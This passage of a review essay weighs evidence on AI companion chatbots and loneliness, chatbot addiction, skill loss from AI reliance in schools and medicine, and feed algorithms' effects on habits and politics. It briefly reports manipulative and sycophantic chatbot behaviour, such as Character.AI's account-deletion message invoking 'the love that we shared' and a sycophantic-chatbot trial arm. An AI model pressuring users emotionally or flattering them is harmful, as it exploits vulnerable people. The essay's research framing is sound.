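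Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described their relationship with them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. By then, 108 of those who returned had stopped using chatbots altogether, so the rise applies only to people who kept using them.

The study's main claim is that sustained companion use lowers well-being by reducing contact with other people. Its data fit that claim but don't test it very well. After adjusting for earlier well-being and end-of-year use, the researchers found no clear direct link between use at the start of the year and well-being at the end. The link was indirect, through end-of-year use, which they measured in the same survey as well-being. They asked about time with other people only in that survey. Someone who became depressed in the tenth month, stopped seeing friends and began chatting more would show the same pattern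 as someone whose chatting had driven friends away.

The associations are also small. A person whose use was one SD more intense than average would have well-being about 0.02 SD lower through reduced contact. People who were happier or used the service more heavily at the start were less likely to return for the second survey. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but they acknowledge that two surveys can't show how companion use and well-being affect each other over time. They also cite a longitudinal study by Folk and Dunn, from the same year, that links turning to AI for companionship with loneliness. That study is also observational, so it leaves the same uncertainty about cause.

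The deactivation experiment chose at random who would stop using AI, so its result suggests that AI use can make people a little lonelier, whether or not loneliness also affects AI use. But people who had used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, as we would expect if hours of use caused the harm. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years, but early adopters probably also differ from later ones in other ways.

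### Self-described addiction

Some people are sure they are addicted to chatbots. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, CHI 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described addictive chatbot use. It found three patterns: escaping into role play, treating a chatbot as a friend or partner, and asking it endless questions. In all three, people can get exactly what they want with almost no effort, which the paper calls the "AI genie" phenomenon.

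*Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, UBC's summary of the study, describes some serious cases. People couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit and saw their work, studies or relationships suffer. One had chest pains when not chatting. Another kept deleting and reinstalling the app. People who try to delete their Character.AI account see a message saying that they will lose "the love that we shared".

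Shen and colleagues acknowledge that critics doubt whether chatbot addiction exists, because a review of earlier work found too little evidence that people suffer consequences or struggle to function. They reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does harm. Dongwook Yoon, the senior researcher, goes further in the UBC summary and calls AI addiction "a growing problem causing many harms".

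The posts are good evidence that some people suffer, since a few credible cases are enough to show that, but they are poor evidence that the problem is common or growing. The researchers searched Reddit for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and looked for posts that fitted an established definition of behavioural addiction, so it isn't surprising that the symptoms in those posts matched the definition. Shen and colleagues describe cases as relatively rare. The posts also can't show whether the chatbot caused the trouble or whether people who were already struggling turned to it.

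Questionnaires can make the problem look much bigger. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions a study in which 76 per cent of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. With a share that high, the questionnaire probably counts a good deal of ordinary use as dependence. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reports that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, and that researchers have borrowed criteria from gaming, social media and other behavioural addictions.

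Attachment may also need its own measure. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes looking for people who can't adapt to losing a particular AI companion, even when an equally capable replacement is available. It presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome. The idea would at least distinguish someone who grieves for a companion after an update from someone who can't get through a working day without a chatbot. Most dependence scales would probably treat these two problems as one.

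### Why the results differ

The studies look less contradictory when their comparisons stand side by side.

| What the researchers compared | People at the start | Assigned by chance? | Result for social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and cold chatbots, four weeks | 2,028 | Yes | No clear difference in social health |
| Sycophantic and neutral chatbots, three weeks | 1,364, including two other groups | Yes | Lower satisfaction, same time with others |
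| Replika and word games, three weeks | 183 | Yes | No clear difference |
| Two weeks and one day without AI | 625 | Yes | Less loneliness, more contact |
| Heavier and lighter ChatGPT users, four weeks | 981 | No | Heavier users lonelier |
| Heavier and lighter Character.AI users, one year | 1,182 | No | Heavier users saw people less |

Everyone compared in the top two rows had a chatbot, so those trials can measure the effect of a chatbot's manner but not the effect of having one. The Replika trial could detect an effect of having a chatbot, but only a large one. The deactivation experiment is the only randomised study in the table that began with people who had already built AI into their lives, and it found effects on both loneliness and contact. When researchers pay new users to chat for ten minutes a day, the chats displace little else in their lives.

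The trials disagree on whether people feel closer to a chatbot as the weeks go by. Feeling understood rose slightly in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues and fell in the one by Kirk and colleagues. The two trials used different models and questions, and half of Kirk's participants were arguing about politics. Guingrich and Graziano describe two other studies with opposite results. In Croes and Antheunis's study, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and liked it less over time. In the study by Chandra, Hernandez and others, people who used a chatbot for emotional support for five weeks became more attached to it but no more dependent on it. Mitsuku was available well before ChatGPT, and a chatbot that soon runs out of things to say is a poor test of the effects of repeated conversation.

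Nearly all of these results rely on self-report. Someone who has spent three weeks answering questions about loneliness may start to notice their own. Randomisation removes this problem when both groups answer the same questions, but it doesn't remove the expectations of people who know they have given up AI for a fortnight. Records of use and behaviour are a useful check, and here they were less dramatic than the ratings. Warm chatbots didn't clearly produce more goodbyes than cold ones, most Replika users said they had stopped, and ChatGPT logs showed no lasting drop in use after the deactivation.

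None of these trials could have found many people like those who post on Reddit about being unable to stop. If one user in 1,000 developed a serious problem that lowered their well-being by 2 SD, the average would fall by 0.002 SD, far less than any of these trials could detect. The roughly 800 people who talked to Kirk's warm versions would probably include no more than one such user. The trials also limited most conversations to a few minutes a day and monitored participants' welfare. A null result for the average participant is therefore compatible with the distress that people report on Reddit.

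Another gap is that no trial that gave people a chatbot lasted longer than five weeks, while many users in the deactivation experiment and the Character.AI panel had already used chatbots for months or years. Repeating the deactivation experiment with people who had used AI for one month, one year and three years, and paying the treatment and control groups the same amount, would help show whether the effect grows with time. Researchers would still need to account for people who tried a chatbot, disliked it and quit before they could be recruited.

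## Reliance on AI and the loss of skill

Someone who stops using ChatGPT after a year has to do some of its work alone, and their ability to do so is separate from how attached they were to it. People rely on an AI system when they act on its output, or hand it a task, instead of using their own judgement or effort. Reliance is appropriate when the system is accurate enough given the harm a mistake could do. Over-reliance means accepting an output that the person should have checked or worked out alone.

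People can also rely on AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. There was no clear difference between doctors with access to GPT-4, whose median score was 76 per cent, and those without it, whose median was 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Skill loss is a decline in what a person can do without AI. It doesn't show up in their performance with AI, because a good tool makes up for the decline. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people's results with AI systematically overestimated how well they later did without it. Those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker players may have asked for help more often.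 People may also never acquire a skill because AI does the work they would have practiced on, which is the more likely danger for students.

### How checking declines

People tend to check a new assistant's answers carefully. If the answers keep being right, checking starts to feel like wasted effort and people do less of it, which makes them less likely to catch a rare error. An error they miss usually looks like another correct answer, so it raises their trust further.

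Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions a month for one person, who can always tell whether an answer is wrong by checking it. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens as the assistant improves and the person checks less.

| Accuracy | Share of answers checked | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 96% | 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
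| 96% | 30% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 99% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Between the first row and the third, the assistant makes 60 fewer errors but the person misses 8 more. In the last row, where the assistant is 99 per cent accurate, the person misses fewer errors than at the start even without checking anything, because nobody can miss more errors than the system makes. The risk is greatest when a system is accurate enough that people stop checking it but still makes enough errors to matter.

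A more accurate system also gives people longer to relax their checking between errors. On average, a system gives 9 correct answers before each error at 90 per cent accuracy, 24 at 96 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. If a person starts with an 80 per cent chance of checking an answer, and each correct answer reduces that chance by 3 per cent of its current value, the chance falls to 61 per cent after 9 correct answers, 39 per cent after 24 and 4 per cent after 99.

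Some of this decline in checking is sensible. If an AI system is 90 per cent accurate, a person has to check ten answers on average to find an error, so checking is worthwhile if missing that error would do more harm than the effort of ten checks. At 96 per cent accuracy, finding an error takes 25 checks on average. A person who stops checking restaurant suggestions is probably right to, but the same habit would be dangerous with drug doses.

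In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

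Part of that gap is the benefit of good advice, because the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than with working alone. Real systems are wrong far less often than the one in the experiment, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Everyone saw ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show whether a longer run of them would have made people less careful.

A system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In a small eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it.

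### Maths practice with GPT-4

The best-known evidence on learning comes from a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

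In one study, some students practised with GPT-4 through an interface like ordinary ChatGPT, others used a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a third group had no AI. During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with the plain version than without AI, and 127 per cent higher with the tutor. When the researchers then tested everyone without AI, students who had used the plain version got grades 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had AI.

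The researchers think students used the plain version as a crutch and missed the practice they needed. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students didn't seem to notice, and those who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned. GPT-4 also made mistakes, so some students may have learned wrong methods from it. A more accurate model would remove that problem but might make students even less inclined to work things out themselves.

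These students were still learning the material, so the trial shows that AI can get in the way of acquiring a skill. It is weaker evidence about skills people already have. Four sessions also can't show whether the deficit would have grown over a school year, or whether students would have changed their habits after a bad mark.

### Fractions, essays and code

Adults who already know how to do something can also perform worse after getting help with it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. One group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the solutions. The researchers removed the sidebar without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of those three problems, and the control group solved 74 per cent.

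That gap was partly an artefact of excluding anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 26 per cent of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group, whose weak participants could get the answers from GPT-5. A second experiment, with 585 people, based exclusions on a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent (d of 0.20). People in the AI group also skipped more problems, which the researchers interpret as giving up, but in this experiment the difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance.

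People who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. But people in the AI group who hadn't used it at all solved 89 per cent, well above the control group. Having access to an AI without using it is unlikely to improve anyone's arithmetic, so the more capable or determined people had probably chosen to do without it. The same self-selection may explain some of the difference between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

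People are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The AI group may have done worse because they had missed a warm-up that the control group got, or because they were irritated at losing the help, especially as their pay didn't depend on their answers. Either effect could wear off by the next day. However, Liu and colleagues cite a study by Barcaui in which undergraduates' poorer performance after AI-assisted coursework lasted.

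*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result from an experiment with essays. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote about it, with or without AI. Access to AI raised their scores on a test they took without AI immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information. The gains faded for those who had the AI write for them.

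The two results are compatible if the effect on skill depends on which part of the work the AI takes over. With fractions, the AI did the calculation that people would later have to do alone, while with essays it freed time for reading, which helps on a test about the topic. A test of writing might have produced a different result.

A much smaller study of writing, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Kosmyna and colleagues, recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG) while 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had more trouble quoting from their own essays. Less brain activity is to be expected while a machine does part of the work, and it doesn't measure how well someone can write. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which some former ChatGPT users wrote unaided. They again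 showed weaker connectivity in some measures, but they had also had less recent practice at writing these essays alone. The study can't show lasting harm, but it is a reason to run a larger one with a proper test of writing.

Liu and colleagues also count a programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) among the studies with small samples. Its 52 developers had to learn an unfamiliar code library, and those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. This is again a failure to learn something new, and it provides little evidence about whether experienced programmers forget what they know.

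Evidence on long-term use is harder to interpret. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to shorter study times and less learning in the logs of ALEKS, a commercial maths platform, but nobody assigned students to use AI. Four of its authors work for the platform's owner, and FutureEd notes that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of shorter and longer interventions. This is slight evidence against harms or benefits accumulating over time, although the studies it compares also differ in many other ways.

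### Endoscopists before and after routine AI use

Studying doctors who have practised for decades is a better way to test whether established skills decline. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics used it only on randomly chosen days.

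*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, performed both sets. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

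Although the days without AI were random, the date the software arrived was not, and other things changed around the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

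The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients from the waiting list may have differed in ways that weren't recorded. Chance may also explain part of the drop. The detection rate fell by 12 percentage points at the clinic where it had been highest, at 39.7 per cent, and an unusually high rate tends to fall even when nothing else changes.

With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was lower than the rate they had achieved without any AI a few months earlier, even though trials suggest that such software adds about 8 percentage points. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that the software only partly made up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

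A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
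| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after AI than before it. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall of about 5 points, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had practiced for many more months by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

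Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish decline, if real, may have been a temporary lapse in attention that goes away once doctors no longer expect help. In a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI held steady over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". The study could not separate the software's effect from ordinary gains in experience.

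### When handing over a skill makes sense

People aren't always worse off for losing a skill. Few regret being slow at long division, because calculators are cheap, almost always available and hardly ever wrong. Maintaining an obsolete skill also takes time away from useful ones. Allan Tucker, another expert who commented on the Polish study, summarises this side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

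The reply is reasonable when people do better overall with the tool. If software raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, but using it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, doctors find more adenomas in total as long as it is on for more than 43 per cent of examinations. In the Polish clinics, though, doctors found adenomas in 24 per cent of patients across all examinations after the software arrived, with and without AI, compared with 28.4 per cent before. Anyone who thinks the software caused the decline therefore can't defend its use by pointing to better overall results.

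The calculator comparison also fails when people need the skill to supervise the system. The figures in the table of missed errors hold only if the person checking can recognise every mistake. Suppose they have lost so much skill that they recognise only half of the mistakes they check. With an accuracy of 96 per cent and half of the answers checked, the number of missed errors rises from 20 to 30. Even checking every answer would leave 20 missed, so telling people to check more is a poor remedy once they have lost the ability to check well.

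Loss of skill also matters when the AI system is unavailable. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist who also commented on the Polish study, gives cyber-attacks and IT failures as examples. An outage matters more to a doctor in the middle of an examination than to a writer who can wait until the next day.

Another reason for students to learn skills that a machine already has is that later skills build on them. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because children who struggle with them tend to have trouble with more advanced mathematics.

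### Tutors, practice and training

The Turkish trial suggests that a different design can prevent most of the harm. Students who used the tutor with this design only matched those who had practised alone, so the trial doesn't show that it taught them anything extra. It also doesn't show which part of the design helped, because the tutor differed from the plain version in more than withholding answers. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes the tutor's support as informed by teachers.

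Other AI tutors have outperformed the alternatives they were tested against. The same paper describes a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which a purpose-built physics tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 SD on most of the measures.

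In the communication trial, people did the work and the AI commented on it, which is the reverse of asking a chatbot for an essay. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a similar arrangement for programming, with tutors that could not supply complete solutions. Learners gained most from the tutor that also let them run and debug their code, but its developers ran the study and each group had fewer than 20 people.

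Most of these trials measured learning soon after the lesson. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), an exploratory trial in British classrooms, recommends following students for several months and using outside exams. In that trial, human tutors reviewed the AI's messages before students saw them and approved the vast majority unchanged. The messages may have been good, or the tutors may have stopped reading carefully. Planting a few bad messages would help show whether the tutors were still checking.

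A tutor that withholds answers protects only the students who use it. Outside a trial, students can open another chatbot that gives the answer at once, so teachers may still need to set some work or exams without AI.

Another way to preserve a skill is to have people practise it regularly without help. The Polish clinics did this by accident, since they left the software off for 47 per cent of examinations after adopting it. If AI use caused the decline, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The decline would then more likely come from a change in attention than from a lack of practice, and the remedy would have to keep doctors attentive when the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would alternate between periods with and without AI in a random order.

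Training people about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Doctors given deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given its ordinary suggestions. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

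Sánchez suggests that doctors form their own view before consulting the system and investigate any disagreement. This keeps them practising and gives them something to compare the output with. But participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments also answered before seeing the AI's answer, and their own judgements still moved towards its bias over time. Those participants rarely learned which answer was right. Doctors who later see the laboratory results for a growth would have a better chance of noticing when they or the software had started making mistakes.

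## Recommender systems and long-term habits

People who use a feed let its software choose what they watch or read next, often several times a day. The software picks some items, the person clicks on a few, and the software uses those clicks to pick the next batch.

This loop can narrow what someone sees without changing what they like. Suppose a feed begins with equal numbers of gardening and football videos, and a man clicks on 12 per cent of the gardening videos he sees and 8 per cent of the football ones. Gardening gets 60 per cent of his clicks, so the next batch is 60 per cent gardening. Gardening then gets 69 per cent of his clicks, and its share of the feed rises to match. After five updates, 88 per cent of his feed is gardening. He would still click on 8 per cent of the football videos he saw, but he sees so few that his click record makes it look as if he has nearly lost interest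 in football.

Critics say that feeds increase the time people spend on them, change people's tastes and change their political attitudes. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a feed could keep someone watching for an extra hour a day without changing their tastes or political attitudes.

### Habit and temptation

Economists call a product habit-forming if using more of it now increases demand for it later. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, represent past use of social media as a habit stock, s. If someone's use in one three-week period is x, their stock at the start of the next period is

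ρ(s + x),

where ρ is the share that carries over. A larger stock makes each further minute more appealing. The model also includes temptation, which leads people to use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Habit alone needn't make anyone worse off, because it can reflect learning how to get more out of a product. Combined with temptation it does more damage, since overuse this month increases use next month.

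To measure both forces, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 and recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over a three-week period, and told them about the offer three weeks before it began. Separately, they gave a random 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting their own daily limits.

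Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent, while the payments lasted. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the same people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than those who had received no offer, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. About a third of the effect therefore remained in the first period without payment, and nearly two thirds of that remained in the second. In the model, the effect fades more slowly over time because the 19-minute reduction itself keeps the habit stock down.

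People predicted this persistence accurately but hardly acted on it. Cutting down before the payments began would have made the paid weeks easier, but they cut down only about 12 per cent as much as the model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. People with neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their future use of the apps by 6 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

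The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, though roughly half of that time moved to other apps. Allcott and colleagues used these results in a model to calculate that people would use the six apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31 per cent, if they had no self-control problems. This is about twice the direct effect of the limits because the model allows habits to weaken over time. But the model also predicts that the effect of the limits would grow during the experiment, when in fact it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. The 48-minute estimate is therefore less reliable than the measured reduction of 22 minutes.

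The experiment tested what happens when people cut down, and the model assumes that habits build up the same way they weaken. The experiment also can't show which features of the apps formed the habit. A March 2026 decision found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, but people can also get into the habit of checking a plain chronological list.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the effect of ranking itself. Over seven weeks, people the researchers moved from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one scored 0.14 SD higher on a combined measure of engagement than people who stayed on the chronological feed.

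*Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), returns to their 2020 experiment and notes that short videos have become far more popular since then. It also compares the experiment's effect on well-being, a gain of 0.09 SD among those paid to cut down, with a later trial in which five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a related measure by about 0.05 SD. In both studies, cutting down brought a modest benefit. The later figure doesn't test the estimates of habit, though, because it measures how people felt, not how much they used the apps afterwards.

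### Filter bubbles and changing tastes

The activist and writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for the isolation of someone who sees only what an algorithm predicts they will like. Long-run data on whether this happens are scarce. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) describes a longitudinal study that found a film recommender exposed users to slightly narrower content, and a study of Google News that found no strong evidence of a filter bubble. The film study measured the variety of recommended films. As the gardening example shows, recommendations can narrow while tastes stay the same.

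Studies of YouTube have produced conflicting findings. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024), one study found a filter bubble that was most pronounced for right-leaning users. Another, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, of 800 political channels found that recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral content over extreme content.

Part of the difficulty is separating the algorithm's choices from the user's. One way is to estimate what people would see if they let the algorithm choose everything. A 2024 study did this for YouTube. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, reports co-author Manoel Ribeiro's view that someone who followed the site's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do. This suggests that people who watch radical videos mostly seek them out. But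 earlier recommendations may have helped to form users' current choices, which the comparison attributes entirely to the users.

Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds on X, compared with 5.4 per cent in their chronological feeds. However, the algorithm also cut posts from news organisations by 58 per cent and increased posts from entertainment accounts by about a fifth. In both feeds, people saw much more from their own side than from the other. In the chronological feed, this can only reflect which accounts they followed and what those accounts posted.

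Researchers can simulate the feedback loop between recommendations and users' tastes for as long as they like. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) used 40,000 labelled news articles to simulate repeated recommendation, and found that polarisation grew more slowly when the researchers added a method for keeping recommendations balanced. But the researchers decided how the simulated readers would respond, so the result can't show how fast real tastes change.

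A more direct test would give people an equal mix of topics again after a year. If the gardening enthusiast still clicked on 8 per cent of football videos, the algorithm would have changed his feed but not his taste. A comparison group with an unpersonalised feed would show whether the algorithm caused any change. Even then, clicks are an imperfect record of taste, because some people click strategically.

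### Experiments on political attitudes

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. For several years this was the main experimental evidence against the idea that feed algorithms drive political division.

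Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and varied how partisan its video recommendations were. Four experiments with nearly 9,000 people found no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. People watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The results are good evidence that one sitting rarely changes anyone's politics, but we can infer very little from them about the effects of a year of daily viewing.

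*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on the posts that seemed most likely to cause hostility. In summer 2024, participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week either moved flagged posts far down the feed or added more of them. Comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds.

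The 1,256 people who finished the experiment rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The two effects were about the same size, although the first group saw 91 per cent fewer flagged posts and the second only 23 per cent more. The intervals are too wide to show how the effect depends on the number of posts.

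Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with three years or more of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. The comparison helps convey the size of the effect, but the study did not measure how long it lasts, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw extra ones reported more. Neither difference was clear in the final survey, which asked instead about emotions over the whole week.

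In summer 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm by randomly assigning people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the trial tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

| Experiment | People | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
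| More partisan recommendations on a copy of YouTube | Nearly 9,000 | 23 minutes on average | None detectable |
| Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 1,256 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| X's algorithm switched on | About 1,200 | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| X's algorithm switched off | About 3,760 | 7 weeks | No clear change (0.02 SD) |

The figure of 0.12 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) combines answers to questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. On one of these questions, 25 per cent of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

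Switching the algorithm on did not affect party loyalty or feelings towards the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. That may be right, but the study would have found the same result if the feed never changed these identities.

### After the algorithm is switched off

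People who switched off X's algorithm did not become less conservative, as would be expected if its effects wore off quickly. A small sample is unlikely to explain this result, because about three times as many people took part in this comparison as in the other, and a reversal of 0.12 SD would almost certainly have shown up.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. After seven weeks, 11.7 per cent of those who had switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had not. At that point, the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm would have contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts. The algorithm can therefore still influence what people see through the accounts they follow, even if they have forgotten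 every post that led them to follow those accounts.

This would also help to explain the null result from Facebook and Instagram in 2020, because people there may already have been following accounts that an algorithm had recommended. Leaving a platform removes those accounts from view. In line with this, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 reduced support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

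The evidence that the effect persists depends on comparing two different groups, since nobody in the experiment on X switched the algorithm on and then off again. People who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control. A better test would turn the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off for another seven for the same people. It would also show how much of the change in attitudes remains when people unfollow the new accounts.

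### Weeks of evidence and years of use

*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) is about teenagers' mental health, but much of its argument applies to any slow effect of a feed. Critics of social media worry about what happens to people who join and then use it for years, but most trials ask long-time users to stop for a few weeks. If someone has developed a habit of comparing themselves with others over two years, three weeks away may do little to break it.

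*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes the same point with the example of people who became fluent by using a platform. They would keep most of their fluency after a week without it, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the platform had taught them very little.

A short trial could miss most of a feed's influence if the effect accumulates slowly. For example, if a feed shifts someone's attitudes by 0.01 SD a week, and they retain 99 per cent of the accumulated shift from one week to the next, the total would approach 1 SD over several years. A seven-week trial that introduced the feed to new users would find a shift of only about 0.07 SD. A trial of the same length that removed the feed from people who had already reached the maximum shift would find an equally small change. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 3,400 people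 in each group.

A feed with no worrying long-term effect could produce the same result. If it shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD a week but only half of the accumulated shift remained a week later, people would again have moved by about 0.07 SD after seven weeks, and they would hardly move any further. Short trials therefore can't rule out large effects over years, but this is no reason to assume such effects exist.

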